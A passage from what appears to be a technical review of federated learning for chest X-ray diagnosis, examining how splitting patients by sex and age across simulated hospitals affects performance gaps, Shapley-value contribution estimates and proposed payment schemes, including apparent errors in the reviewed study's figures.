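$$\zeta \cdot \frac{L - \mu}{2\mu L}$$

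away from the pooled optimum. In the 100/0 split, $\zeta$ is 1.5 and the steepness is 1 at one hospital and 3 at the other, so the limit is 0.5. The actual shift is also 0.5 (from −0.5 to 0), which makes this example a worst case for its level of disagreement and steepness.

In the 75/25 split, each hospital has some patients of both sexes, which makes the hospitals' losses more alike. The disagreement is 0.75 and the losses have steepness 1.5 and 2.5, so $w$ shifts by only 0.1. A 60/40 split would shift it by 0.015. Because mixing shrinks both the disagreement and the difference in steepness, moderate differences in hospitals' sex ratios should matter far less than complete separation of the sexes.

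### When one model suits both groups

The example depends on women and men having different best values for $w$, on their losses differing in steepness, and on long local training. If any of these fails, the split no longer affects the result. For instance, if the men's loss were $(w+1)^2/2$, as steep as the women's, every split would give $w = 0$, the same as pooled training.

The main objection is to the first condition. A neural network has millions of parameters, and if one setting of them fits both women and men well, the groups' optima coincide. A network can identify sex from a chest X-ray almost perfectly, so it could even learn separate rules for women and men. Suppose the model has one parameter for women's scans, $u$, and another for men's, $v$, and their best values are $u = 1$ and $v = -1$. The model can use both values at once, so the two groups' optima don't conflict.

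In the 100/0 split, both parameters start at 0. In the first round, the women's hospital moves $u$ to 1 and the men's hospital leaves it at 0, so the average is 0.5. The average reaches 0.75 after the second round and 0.999 after the tenth, and $v$ rises in the same way. The split slows training but does not change the final model. This is consistent with Wang's formula, because $\zeta$ is zero when no hospital can lower its loss by moving away from the shared optimum.

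Some evidence supports the objection. The sex mix barely affected the chest X-ray models of Alloula and colleagues, which suggests that the same parameters suit women and men. It affected their skin-lesion models more, so the split between hospitals could matter more there. Pandl and colleagues found that the split between their simulated X-ray hospitals had no significant effect on the gap between young and old patients.

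Even when the optima differ, the difference may be small in practice. Recall that fluid around the lungs appeared in 28% of older patients' images in MIMIC-CXR and 16% of younger patients'. Take a model so simple that it gives every patient the same probability of having the condition, and suppose one hospital treats only older patients and an equally large one only younger patients. Pooled training would arrive at 22%. In the usual kind of model, the parameter is the logarithm of the odds rather than the probability itself, so the average of the two hospitals' parameters gives

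$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{0.28}{0.72} + \ln\frac{0.16}{0.84}\right) = -1.30$$

which is a probability of 21.4%. Complete separation by age lowers everyone's score by 0.6 percentage points. This slightly disadvantages the older patients, whose scores were already too low, but leaves the AUROC unchanged, because all scores move together.

The objection is weaker than it looks. A network that fits every training scan may have memorised some of them, and many different parameter settings can fit the same scans. Federated and pooled training could therefore both reach a low training loss and still differ in how well they work for new patients from each group. Hospitals' labels can also conflict. If one hospital's doctors often miss a disease in women, no model can fit all the labels unless it can tell the hospitals apart, and the optima differ again. The quadratic examples cannot show how often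 this happens, and Wang makes no claims about fairness or about losses as complicated as those of neural networks.

### Hospitals of unequal size

When hospitals differ in size, the result also depends on how the server weights them. According to *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), servers typically weight participants either by their number of examples or equally. With equal weights, the result can differ from pooled training even if each hospital takes only one local step. Suppose one hospital has 3,000 scans, a third of them of women, and another has 1,000, all of women. Half of the network's scans are of women, but equal weights would give the same result as pooled training on data in which two thirds are.

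Weighting by size restores the link for a single step, but not for a whole epoch of local training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, noticed that larger hospitals then count for more than their share of the data. A hospital with three times as many scans takes three times as many steps per epoch, so its copy of the model moves further, and the server also gives that copy three times the weight. If the steps are small, hospital $i$'s effective weight is

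$$\frac{p_i \tau_i}{\sum_j p_j \tau_j}$$

where $p_i$ is its share of the scans and $\tau_i$ is its number of local steps. In the example, the larger hospital's 75% of the scans earns it 90% of the weight. Women's effective share of the training data is then $0.9 \times \tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 = 40\%$, although half of the scans are of women.

The table uses the same two losses as before. In one version, the smaller hospital has only women and the larger one is a third women. In the other, the smaller hospital has only men and the larger one is two thirds women. The whole network is half women in both versions. Each cell gives the shared $w$, followed by the women's and men's losses.

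| Training | Smaller hospital has only women | Smaller hospital has only men |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | −0.50 (1.13 and 0.38) | −0.50 (1.13 and 0.38) |
| One epoch of small steps, weights by size | −0.64 (1.34 and 0.20) | −0.33 (0.89 and 0.67) |
| To each hospital's optimum, weights by size | −0.29 (0.83 and 0.77) | −0.40 (0.98 and 0.54) |
| To each hospital's optimum, equal weights | 0.14 (0.37 and 1.96) | −0.60 (1.28 and 0.24) |

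When the smaller hospital has only women, the shared model is worse for women than a pooled model if each hospital trains for one epoch of small steps, but better for them if each hospital trains to its optimum. In one epoch, the larger hospital takes more steps and so has more influence. Once a hospital reaches its optimum, extra steps add no influence, and the shared model is better for women because the men's steeper loss counts for less than in pooled training. Real training falls between these two cases, so the direction of the effect is hard to predict from the hospitals' sizes and sex ratios alone.

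Because the three chest X-ray collections differ in size, the formula gives MIMIC-CXR about 69% of the influence, CheXpert 24% and the NIH collection 6% with equal epochs and small steps, although the NIH has 16% of the images. The NIH's patients are also younger. The youngest 30% of its scans come from people up to about 38 years old, compared with 52 in the other two collections. A network built from the full collections would therefore give young patients less influence than their share of the scans, even if the server weighted every hospital by size.

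Pandl and colleagues avoided this problem by using hospitals of equal size. In their sex experiments, they kept the network half women in the 50/50, 75/25 and 100/0 splits, so these splits differ only in the imbalance between hospitals. Their remaining split keeps each collection's original sex ratio, which makes the network about 44% women. Comparing it with the 50/50 split tests the effect of changing the whole network's sex ratio.

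## Controlled splits by sex and age across six simulated hospitals

Pandl and colleagues used real X-rays to test how much uneven patient groups matter. They divided the three public chest X-ray collections among six simulated hospitals, trained a shared model, then moved patients between hospitals and trained again. Four versions of the hospital network differ in how women and men are distributed, and four in how young and old patients are.

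### Building the six hospitals

Pandl and colleagues set aside 20% of each collection for testing and drew the scans for two simulated hospitals from the rest. They divided the data by patient, so no one's X-rays appeared in both the training and the test data.

In the sex experiments, each hospital had 28,000 scans for training and 7,000 for validation (testing the model during training on scans it is not learning from). The NIH collection limited these numbers because the most extreme split needs an NIH hospital with only scans of women, and the collection had just 38,776 of those outside the test set.

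For the age experiments, the researchers used the 30% of scans from the youngest patients and the 30% from the oldest patients in each collection, leaving out the middle 40%. The NIH collection had at most 26,908 scans in each age group, so the simulated hospitals in these experiments were smaller, with 20,800 training and 5,200 validation scans. The oldest group begins at about age 57 in the NIH collection and about 71 in the other two, so a 60-year-old counts as old in the NIH collection but is in the omitted middle group in the Boston collection.

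The researchers then assigned patients to the hospitals in four ways. The table shows the splits by sex. The splits by age work the same way, with young patients in place of women.

| Split | Women at the first hospital of each pair | Women at the second hospital | Women in the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| As is | 41% to 47%, as in the collection | Same as the first | About 44% |
| 50/50 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
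| 75/25 | 75% | 25% | 50% |
| 100/0 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

In the 75/25 split, for example, the first NIH hospital has 21,000 training scans of women and 7,000 of men, and the second has the reverse. All three pairs follow the same pattern in any one experiment.

The hospitals trained a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network already trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large photograph collection. The model scored each X-ray for the eight labels shared by the X-ray collections. In each round, every hospital trained for one epoch, which took 875 steps in the sex experiments and 650 in the age experiments, and the server averaged the results. Training stopped when the average validation loss had not improved for ten rounds, and the researchers tested the model from the best round.

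The researchers ran each of the eight versions 40 times with different random seeds, which fix a computer's random choices, such as which patients go into the test set. They compared the splits with paired t-tests and counted a difference as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. A paired test compares two splits run by run, so a difficult test set in one run lowers both scores and hardly changes the difference between them.

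### What the controls remove

Because all the hospitals are the same size, each collection gets a third of the influence, even though Boston has more than three times as many scans as the NIH.

Taking two hospitals from each collection controls for differences in scanners and labels. An NIH hospital full of women and an NIH hospital full of men have the same machines, radiologists and labelling program, so none of these can explain a difference between them. The original collections would not allow this comparison, because their shares of women are all between 41% and 47% and they differ in many other ways.

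In the three balanced splits, every collection also supplies equal numbers of women and men, so the training data contain no link between sex and collection. This control makes the result easier to interpret but less realistic, since a real hospital with unusually old patients probably also has its own machines and way of writing reports.

The design does not control for every difference between the groups. A hospital that receives only old patients also receives more cases of disease and probably more bedside X-rays. The experiment therefore measures the effect of moving whole groups of patients, including these other differences.

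### What each comparison tests

In the sex experiments, comparing "as is" with 50/50 tests the effect of network-wide imbalance, and comparing the three balanced splits with one another tests the effect of imbalance between hospitals. Moving from "as is" to 50/50 raises the number of women's training scans from about 73,700 to 84,000, out of 168,000, and removes small differences between collections in the share of women. "As is" and 100/0 differ in both network-wide balance and balance between hospitals, so comparing them cannot separate the two effects.

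In the age experiments, "as is" and 50/50 are almost the same condition, because the youngest 30% and the oldest 30% of a collection are equal in size. The two NIH hospitals together use 52,000 of the roughly 53,800 young and old scans outside the test set. Even if all the unused scans came from one group, the share of young patients would be between 48% and 52%. The other two collections have more scans to draw from, but a random draw from two equal groups also gives close to a 50/50 mix.

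The "as is" and 50/50 age splits are nearly the same experiment, so the age experiments don't really test network-wide imbalance. Comparing the two is still useful, because any difference in their results shows roughly how much results vary when nothing important has changed.

### The results

The table gives AUROC in per cent, so 81.64 means 0.8164. Gaps are in percentage points, and a positive gap means a higher AUROC for women or young patients.

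| Split | Overall AUROC, sex experiments | Women minus men | Overall AUROC, age experiments | Young minus old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As is | 81.64 | 0.111 | 81.18 | 5.239 |
| 50/50 | 81.63 | 0.151 | 81.20 | 5.245 |
| 75/25 | 81.65 | 0.164 | 81.18 | 5.231 |
| 100/0 | 81.62 | 0.119 | 81.14 | 5.259 |

The overall AUROCs come from the October 2025 article and have 95% confidence intervals of about ±0.05 points. The gaps come from a chart in the preprint that Pandl and colleagues posted in May 2022, and they agree with the article where they can be checked. The article proposes paying hospitals from a fund that shrinks as the gap grows, and the payments in the 100/0 age split imply an average gap of 5.26 points.

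The age gap is much larger than the sex gap. Out of 10,000 random pairs of one ill and one healthy person, the model ranks about 15 more pairs correctly for women than for men, a gap of 0.15 points. It ranks about 520 more correctly for young patients than for old ones.

Overall AUROC hardly depended on the split. The sex experiments showed no significant differences, and the only significant difference in the age experiments was a drop of 0.06 from 50/50 to 100/0. Pandl and colleagues suggest that this happened because federated learning works better when data are spread equally. That is plausible, but they made 12 comparisons of overall AUROC, six for sex and six for age, so one false positive at a threshold of 0.05 would not be surprising. Even the "as is" and 50/50 splits, which are practically the same for age, differ by 0.02.

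The age experiments scored almost half a point lower overall than the sex experiments. Their hospitals had a quarter fewer training scans, none of them from middle-aged patients, so the difference is weak evidence about the effect of age imbalance.

### The gap between women and men

Three of the six comparisons between sex splits were significant. The gap was smaller in the "as is" split than in the 50/50 and 75/25 splits, and smaller in the 100/0 split than in the 75/25 split. The largest of these differences was 0.053 points, or about five pairs in 10,000.

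In their summary table, Pandl and colleagues write that the bias "rises slightly despite balance" from "as is" to 50/50, but experiments with pooled data would also predict a rise. More scans of women helped women slightly more than men. Balancing a dataset narrows a gap when the smaller group is also the worse-served one. Women were the smaller group in this network, but the model already ranked their scans slightly better, so adding more scans of women widened the gap.

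Moving women and men to separate hospitals had a less orderly effect. The gap went from 0.151 at 50/50 to 0.164 at 75/25, which was not a significant change, and then fell to 0.119 at 100/0. These results differ from the earlier example with two hospitals and quadratic losses, where partial separation of the sexes shifts the shared model slightly and complete separation shifts it further in the same direction. Perhaps partial separation has no measurable effect and complete separation moves the gap a few hundredths of a point towards men. The results could also be due to chance, since a stricter threshold that allowed for several comparisons might have left fewer of them significant.

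The sex gap is so small that even its direction is uncertain. The test data come from 20% of each collection in its natural proportions, so about 54% of the women's test scans but 48% of the men's are from Boston. If the model's AUROC were 2 to 3 points higher on Boston patients than on patients elsewhere, and equal for both sexes within each collection, women would come out ahead by roughly 0.12 to 0.18 points, about the size of the whole gap. This is an approximation, because AUROC on combined data also compares patients from different collections. The effect would be similar in all four splits, so it would not explain the differences between them.

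The direction of the gap also seems to have varied from run to run. The payments in the sex-based 100/0 split imply an average absolute gap of about 0.23 points, roughly twice the average signed gap of 0.119. If every run had favoured women, the two averages would be equal, so some runs must have favoured men. This inference is tentative because the payments for the "as is" split add up to more than the whole fund, so they must contain an error.

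Other studies find almost no gap, or one that favours men, as Rafferty and Rajan did. *CLARiTy* (2025), which presents a newer kind of network for chest X-rays, reports AUROCs of 0.809 for men and 0.806 for women on the NIH test set. The gap shrinks to 0.001 when the network uses larger images.

For a single disease, the difference can be much larger. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Fairness-aware training improves pneumonia AI performance across sexes*, a team led by radiologist Matteo Haupt tested a pneumonia model on 1,000 X-rays from a subset of the NIH collection, with equal numbers of ill and healthy patients of each sex. The AUROC was 0.882 for men and 0.837 for women. This 4.5-point gap is about as large as the age gap in the federated experiment.

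Pandl and colleagues report a single gap for all eight labels together, including pneumonia. Large gaps in opposite directions could cancel out in that figure. Their result supports the claim that the distribution of women and men hardly affects the average gap, but it does not show whether the distribution matters for any one disease.

### The gap between young and old patients

The four age gaps all lie between 5.231 and 5.259 points, and no difference between them was significant. Completely separating young and old patients changed the gap by 0.014 points compared with the 50/50 split, which is less than 0.3% of the gap. The same number of runs was enough to detect significant differences of 0.04 to 0.05 points in the sex experiments. The age gap may vary more from run to run, but a change of about half a point would probably have shown up.

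For this network and these collections, then, a hospital with only old patients neither widens the gap nor helps old patients by concentrating their data. This is good evidence against the concern, which Pandl and colleagues cite from earlier work, that uneven hospitals greatly increase bias.

In their summary table, they write that the age gap "increases further" at 75/25, but that split has the smallest of the four gaps, and their tests found no significant difference. In the discussion, they write that the distribution of scans had a significant effect for some age splits and none for the sex splits. This is right for overall AUROC, where the only significant difference was between two age splits. But for the gap between groups, all the significant differences were between sex splits.

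Another figure in the table, which puts the age gap at about seven times the sex gap, does not fit the data. The totals put the age gap at 32 to 47 times the sex gap, depending on the split. The age gap is much larger either way.

Neither ratio compares sex and age fairly, because the age gap is between the youngest 30% and the oldest 30% of patients. Leaving out the middle 40% makes the gap larger than it would be between the younger and older halves. The youngest and oldest 30% have average age percentiles of 15 and 85, which are 70 apart, while the averages for the two halves are 50 apart. If performance fell steadily with age percentile, the gap between halves would be about 5.24 × 50/70, or 3.7 points, which is still more than 20 times the sex gap.

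Leaving out the middle age range also affects training. The training data included no one between about 39 and 56 at the NIH and no one between about 53 and 70 at Stanford and in Boston. Rafferty and Rajan found that an ordinary model worked best for patients aged 40 to 64, so the experiment excludes many of the patients for whom chest X-ray models usually do well. A real network would train on all of them, and their scans might improve the models' performance for both younger and older patients.

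### An AUROC gap and a sensitivity gap can disagree

Pandl and colleagues note that the combined model Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained in 2020 had higher sensitivity for older patients for five of the seven diseases, which seems to contradict the age gap. They warn that the two results are not directly comparable, because the older one concerns sensitivity rather than AUROC.

A model can be worse at separating ill from healthy patients among the old than among the young, yet find a larger share of the ill old patients. In a hypothetical example, scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every group. Healthy young patients average 0 and ill ones 1.5, while healthy old patients average 0.7 and ill ones 1.9. The old patients' scores are higher overall, as one would expect in a group with more disease, but the averages for ill and healthy patients are closer together.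 The AUROC is 0.86 for the young and 0.80 for the old, a gap similar to the one in the federated experiment. If the hospital flags everyone above 1.0, it finds 82% of the ill old patients and 69% of the ill young ones, but it also wrongly flags 38% of healthy old patients and 16% of healthy young ones.

A higher AUROC for younger patients therefore does not show that the model misses more disease in older patients, and the federated experiment did not measure errors at a decision threshold.

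### Is the age gap "purely algorithm-driven"?

The age gap hardly changes when young and old patients are equally common at every hospital. Pandl and colleagues conclude in their summary table that the gap is "purely algorithm-driven", but equal numbers don't rule out other causes, such as differences in the patients' diseases, the labels or the difficulty of the images.

Balancing the number of scans from young and old patients does not balance their disease rates. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* reports that in MIMIC-CXR, the label for an enlarged heart applies to 15.3% of images of patients under 60 and 24.0% of images of older patients. "No finding" is 17 percentage points less common in the older group. Older patients who do not have a given disease are therefore more likely to have another one, which makes the ranking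 task harder.

The mix of patients without pneumonia can by itself create an AUROC gap between age groups. Suppose a model ranks a patient with pneumonia above one with clear lungs 95% of the time, and above one with another lung problem 70% of the time, at every age. Among patients without pneumonia, 70% of the young and 50% of the old have clear lungs, and the rest have other lung problems. The AUROC is then 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 = 0.875 for the young and 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 0.825 for the old. Balancing the training data would not remove this 5-point gap.

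Real models show the same tendency. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) used a language model to estimate how likely each patient was to have a finding before anyone looked at the X-ray, then compared the quarter of patients with the lowest probability to the quarter with the highest.

| Finding | AUROC, least likely quarter | AUROC, most likely quarter |
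|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.831 | 0.738 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.809 | 0.728 |
| Consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) | 0.854 | 0.778 |
| Oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 0.900 | 0.812 |

The federated experiment's labels include all four findings, and each difference was significant. The differences are larger than the age gap, although they compare the top and bottom quarters rather than age groups. Older patients more often have a high pretest probability of disease, which probably explains some of the age gap. The study did not break down its results by age, so it cannot show how much.

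Label errors could also contribute. Most of the labelling programs tested made more errors on patients over 80, and using equal numbers of old and young patients' scans does not remove these errors from the training or test data. Pandl and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not account for differences in how difficult each group is to diagnose, which is hard to reconcile with the entry in the summary table.

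The gap differs across hospitals, which one would not expect if the training algorithm alone caused it. On the NIH test set, the smaller-image version of *CLARiTy* had its lowest AUROC, 0.749, for patients under 40, compared with 0.805 for those aged 40 to 59 and 0.798 for those aged 75 and over. The researchers attribute this to several diseases being rarer in young patients. If the federated models showed the same reversal on their NIH test scans, the gap in the other two collections would have to exceed the 5.2-point average.

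*Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration* reports another pattern in a model tested on X-rays of American veterans. The model's AUROC was fairly stable across age groups for every finding except atelectasis, even though most findings became more common with age. This suggests that disease frequency alone does not explain differences in performance between groups.

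*Discriminating HFrEF vs HFpEF from chest radiographs* (2026) reports a gap in the same direction as the federated one. Its DenseNet-121, the same kind of network, had to tell heart failure in which the heart pumps too weakly from heart failure in which it pumps normally but fills poorly. The AUROC was 0.731 (confidence interval 0.628 to 0.819) for patients up to 65 and 0.557 (0.446 to 0.655) for those aged 65 to 80. The study was small, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly.

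Pandl and colleagues did not train a pooled model on the same 124,800 scans, so their experiment cannot show whether federated training in particular caused the age gap. *FairMed-FL* (2025) also split public chest X-ray collections by sex and age, and it found smaller gaps under federated training than in models trained on a single client's data. This comparison helps show whether a hospital gains by joining a network, but it does not measure the effect of averaging itself.

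### How far the result reaches

The simulated hospitals all come from three American collections, which limits the variety of scanners and labels in the experiment. The 40 runs redraw training and test sets from the same patients, so the confidence intervals describe how much the result would change with another draw from these collections, and it could change more with a fourth collection.

The experiment also tests only one amount of local training, one epoch per round. That epoch is 650 or 875 steps, which is not short, so the small effect is reassuring for networks that exchange models about once per epoch. It may not stay small if hospitals train for five or ten epochs per round to reduce communication, since more local training should in theory strengthen the effect of the split.

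The six simulated hospitals are also equal in size, unlike those in many real networks, and Pandl and colleagues list the effect of unequal sizes on bias as an open question.

The way the researchers calculated the totals adds a smaller uncertainty. They estimated each hospital's contribution with a shortcut that extracts image features with the shared network, fits a simple classifier to each hospital's features and combines the classifiers' outputs. The total AUROC is the sum of these estimates plus the 50% that guessing would achieve, so it may describe the six combined classifiers rather than the averaged model that hospitals would use. The two differ only in the last step, from features to scores, so they probably behave alike, but a difference of a few hundredths of a point would change the comparisons between the sex splits.

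## Tracing the gap to individual hospitals

Moving patients between the six hospitals barely changed the total gaps, but individual hospitals can still affect a gap in opposite directions. If one hospital makes the shared model favour women and another makes it favour men by the same amount, the total gap is zero. Pandl and colleagues therefore calculated each hospital's contribution to each gap with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's result among its members.

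### The Shapley value of a gap

A hospital's Shapley value is the average change it makes to the result by joining, taken over all the coalitions it could join. For a set $D$ of $N$ hospitals, hospital $i$ gets

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{1}{\binom{N-1}{|S|}} \left[ U(S \cup \{i\}) - U(S) \right]$$

where $S$ is a coalition without hospital $i$ and $U$ is the result that coalition achieves. The two fractions average first over coalitions of the same size and then over the sizes. Most researchers let $U$ be the model's performance, but it can also be a signed gap, such as women's AUROC minus men's.

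Suppose a model trained by hospital A alone has a gap of +0.04, which favours women, a model trained by hospital B alone has a gap of −0.03, and the joint model has a gap of +0.02. With no hospitals, predictions are random guesses, so the gap is 0. If A joins first, the gap changes from 0 to +0.04. If A joins after B, the gap changes from −0.03 to +0.02, an increase of 0.05. A's Shapley value is the average of the two changes, +0.045. B's changes are −0.03 and −0.02, so its value is −0.025. The two values sum to +0.02, the joint model's gap. Removing each hospital in turn from the joint model gives +0.05 for A and −0.02 for B, which sum to +0.03 instead.

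The calculation has to use signed gaps. With absolute gaps (0.04 for A alone, 0.03 for B alone and 0.02 for both together), A would get 0.015 and B 0.005, so both would seem to add bias, although adding B halves A's gap.

Shapley values are also additive, so a hospital's contribution to the gap equals its contribution to women's AUROC minus its contribution to men's. A contribution of +0.01 could come from a hospital that raises women's AUROC by 0.05 and men's by 0.04, or from one that leaves women's AUROC unchanged and lowers men's by 0.01. Pandl and colleagues report only the difference, so their results cannot distinguish these cases.

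### One trained model instead of 63

Exact Shapley values require a separately trained model for every coalition. Six hospitals can form 63 coalitions, so eight splits with 40 runs each would have taken 20,160 federated trainings. Pandl and colleagues instead used SaFE, a shortcut that Kumar, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Towards More Efficient Data Valuation in Healthcare Federated Learning using Ensembling*. SaFE requires only the one model that all six hospitals trained together. Each hospital fits a logistic regression that predicts disease scores from the features this model extracts from the hospital's scans. For each coalition, the server then combines the outputs of its members' regressions and measures the AUROC and the gap.

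Testing all 63 coalitions took 4.56 seconds. Each extra hospital doubles the number of coalitions, so Pandl and colleagues estimate that testing every coalition of 20 hospitals would take about 21 hours.

The shortcut measures only a hospital's contribution to the last step, which turns features into scores. It misses the hospital's effect on the features themselves, because all 63 coalitions use the same ones. If one hospital's poor scans make the network worse at reading women's X-rays, women's AUROC falls in every coalition, including those without that hospital, and the calculation attributes the drop to all six hospitals. The shortcut also makes a hospital that treats only men look better than it should, because its "standalone" model uses features trained partly on women's X-rays from the other hospitals.

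Pandl, Huang and colleagues (2023) checked the shortcut in *Scalable Data Point Valuation in Decentralized Learning* by training a model for each of the seven possible coalitions of three hospitals, using the same network and X-ray collections as the 2025 article. They compared the estimated and exact values by cosine similarity, which is 100% when two sets of values have the same proportions. The similarity was 99.3% when every hospital had a mixture of the three collections and 97.25% when each hospital had a different collection.

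These scores are less impressive than they look. With one collection per hospital, the exact values ranged only from 8.9 points of AUROC for the NIH to 11.0 for CheXpert, so giving all three hospitals the same value would have scored above 99%. But a rival method that also relies on one model's features scored 99.97%, so the shared features were probably not the main source of error. The check covered only overall AUROC, so it did not test how well the shortcut estimates contributions to a gap, which can be far smaller and have opposite signs.

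### Which hospitals pushed which way

For sex, the larger a group's share of a hospital's patients, the more that hospital generally pushed the gap in the group's favour. In the 100/0 split, all three hospitals with only women pushed it towards women, and all three with only men pushed it towards men. These contributions partly cancelled out, so the total gap was only 0.119 points even though the six hospitals were very different.

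A hospital's effect on the gap depends on more than its share of women. In the "as is" split, the CheXpert hospitals pushed the gap towards women and the others towards men, although CheXpert has the smallest share of women of the three collections.

Pandl and colleagues contradict themselves on age. In the text, they write that all hospitals favoured young patients regardless of the split, but in their summary table, they write that the direction "flips between clients" in the 100/0 split, as it did for sex.

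The payments that hospitals received from a fund help to settle this, because a hospital's payment falls linearly as its contribution to the gap rises. A hospital that received the average payment therefore made the average contribution. In the 100/0 age split, the average payment was 9.5 units, and the average contribution was a sixth of the 5.26-point gap, or about 0.9 points towards the young. The three hospitals with only old patients received 9.6, 9.7 and 22.1 units. The first two must have pushed the gap towards the young by roughly 0.9 points each, and only the third could have pushed it towards the old. These figures are approximate because the payments are averages over 40 runs, but they rule out a complete flip, in which all three hospitals would have pushed the gap towards the old.

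A hospital with only old patients can have a contribution that favours the young because the Shapley value divides the whole gap among the hospitals, whatever caused it. If old patients were harder to diagnose for any model, and every coalition had the same 5-point gap, each of the six hospitals would get a contribution of 0.83 points regardless of whom it treated. The difference in contribution between two hospitals drawn from the same collection is therefore more informative than the sign of either contribution. By that measure, the age results agree with the sex results, since each hospital with only old patients contributed less to the gap favouring the young than its young-only counterpart.

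### Paying hospitals for performance or for fairness

Pandl and colleagues wanted these numbers for a practical reason. Taking part in federated training costs a hospital money, and in most networks every member gets the final model however much it contributed. They propose a fund of 60 units, for example 10 from each hospital, and pay hospital $i$

$$R_i = \frac{\varphi_i}{0.5} \times 60$$

where $\varphi_i$ is its contribution to the overall AUROC. A perfect model would pay out the whole fund. At an AUROC of 0.816, the hospitals share 38 units, and the rest goes back to whoever paid it in.

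Paying hospitals only for performance can favour those whose patients the model already serves well. In the 100/0 age split, the young-only hospital with Boston scans earned 7.58 units and the old-only one 7.03. This difference was small, and there was none between the two NIH hospitals. Pandl and colleagues still warn of a vicious circle, in which a hospital with badly served patients earns less, buys worse equipment and then serves its patients even worse. They make the same argument about hospitals with mostly women, but their data do not support it. The only significant differences by sex were between NIH hospitals, where those with mostly men contributed more.

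Their second scheme pays hospitals more in total when the gap is smaller, with a total payout of $60 \times (1 - |\text{gap}|)$ units. The hospital that pushes hardest in the direction of the gap gets nothing, and the others share the payout in proportion to how far their contributions are from that hospital's. In the two-hospital example, with a fund of 20 units instead of 60, B would get all 19.6 units paid out and A would get none.

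Payments under this scheme depend on how the hospitals' contributions compare, and hardly at all on the size of the differences. If A and B had contributed +0.011 and +0.009 instead, B would still get all 19.6 units. In the 100/0 sex split, the gap was only about a tenth of a point, but the fund paid out nearly all its 60 units, and individual hospitals received between 7.7 and 12.4. The hospitals also have little to gain together, because closing the 5.26-point age gap would raise the total payout only from 56.8 to 60 units.

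Another problem Pandl and colleagues point out is that a hospital cannot easily predict which group the final model will favour. A hospital whose patients are mostly women loses money if the gap favours women and gains money if it favours men. In the sex experiments, the direction of the gap probably varied from run to run.

Paying for fairness separately makes sense if the hospitals that improve performance are different from those that improve fairness. Pejo (2026) tested this in *Beyond performance-wise Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, using census records and small photographs split among 4 or 20 participants. The rank correlation between a participant's contributions to accuracy and to fairness was between −0.16 and 0.01, so paying for accuracy alone could penalise participants who make a model fairer. This is indirect evidence about hospitals, because Pejo used no medical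 data and measured fairness by demographic parity. The scores also varied a lot, which by itself would weaken any correlation.

Contribution scores are also noisy. In the "as is" sex split, the first NIH hospital contributed 3.9 points on average, but single runs typically differed from this by about 1.4 points, judging from the confidence interval. Some of that variation is real, because the hospital had different patients in each run. In practice, though, a network would probably train its model only once, and a payment based on that run's score could easily be a third too high or too low.

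The method of averaging also matters. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (Geimer, Fiz and State, 2024) compared eight methods on small images. When the data were spread most unevenly, the participants' rewards were off by more than 10% on average, even with the best methods. *FedRandom* (2026) describes the same instability and proposes averaging the scores from several methods. This reduces random variation but would not correct an error that all the methods share.

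### The NIH and CheXpert payments look exchanged

Readers can check the payments for performance because Pandl and colleagues give the formula and the Shapley values. The table shows the average per hospital in the "as is" sex split.

| Collection | Shapley value, in points of AUROC | Payment according to the formula | Payment reported in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 4.13 | 4.96 | 6.98 |
| CheXpert | 5.81 | 6.98 | 4.96 |
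| MIMIC-CXR | 5.88 | 7.05 | 7.05 |

The NIH and CheXpert figures are swapped. The same happens in both 100/0 splits, and the preprint by Pandl and colleagues has the same figures. The summary table lists NIH as the lowest contributor and CheXpert as the lowest paid, although payment is proportional to contribution.

The Shapley values are probably the ones labeled with the correct hospitals, since the NIH hospital also had the lowest exact value in the 2023 check. That paper is not conclusive, though, because its text gives the same shortcut estimate, 7.831 points, for both CheXpert and the NIH.

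If the hospitals fund the pool themselves, mislabeling them changes which ones appear to lose money. In this split, each hospital effectively pays 6.3 units towards the payout, so those that receive 4.96 units lose about 1.4 each. According to the text, these are the CheXpert hospitals, but they are probably the NIH ones.

The exchange also affects one of the article's main conclusions. Pandl and colleagues combine three funds, one each for performance, the sex gap and the age gap, and report totals of 21.1 units for each NIH hospital, 24.9 for each CheXpert hospital and 23.6 for each MIMIC-CXR hospital. They conclude that the CheXpert hospitals earn the least for performance but the most once the fairness funds are included.

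If only the performance payments are listed under the wrong names, CheXpert was already almost level with MIMIC-CXR and needed only a small gain to overtake it. If the names are also wrong in the other two funds, the NIH hospitals overtake the rest. The second explanation fits better. The sex gap favoured women, and only the CheXpert hospitals pushed it in that direction, so they should have received the smallest payment from the sex fund. The text instead lists their payment as the largest, at 11.3 units, and the NIH hospitals' payment as the smallest, at 9.8.

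Other figures are also wrong. The three payments reported for a CheXpert hospital add up to 30.0 units, not 24.9. The payments from the age fund total only 48.9 units, which under the formula would require an age gap of about 19 points. The idea that fairness payments can change the order of the hospitals is sound, but these totals are weak evidence of how much the order changes or which hospitals move.

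### Wrong labels at half of the hospitals

Pandl and colleagues also tested whether payment for performance would encourage hospitals to correct their labels. Using the "as is" sex split, they randomly flipped 2.5%, 5% or 7.5% of the labels at one hospital in each pair from the same collection and left the other hospital's labels unchanged. They chose this range because an earlier study estimated that about 7.4% of CheXpert's labels are wrong.

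As in the earlier pneumonia example, a low error rate can make most of the positive labels wrong. For a disease that affects 5% of patients, flipping 7.5% of the labels makes about 60% of the positive labels wrong.

The table shows payments before and after flipping, averaged over 12 runs. Pandl and colleagues do not state the flip rate or say which figure belongs to which collection. The rate is presumably 7.5%, because the effect grew with the rate. The names below assume the same exchange as above, which fits their remark that the effect was much larger for the NIH hospitals.

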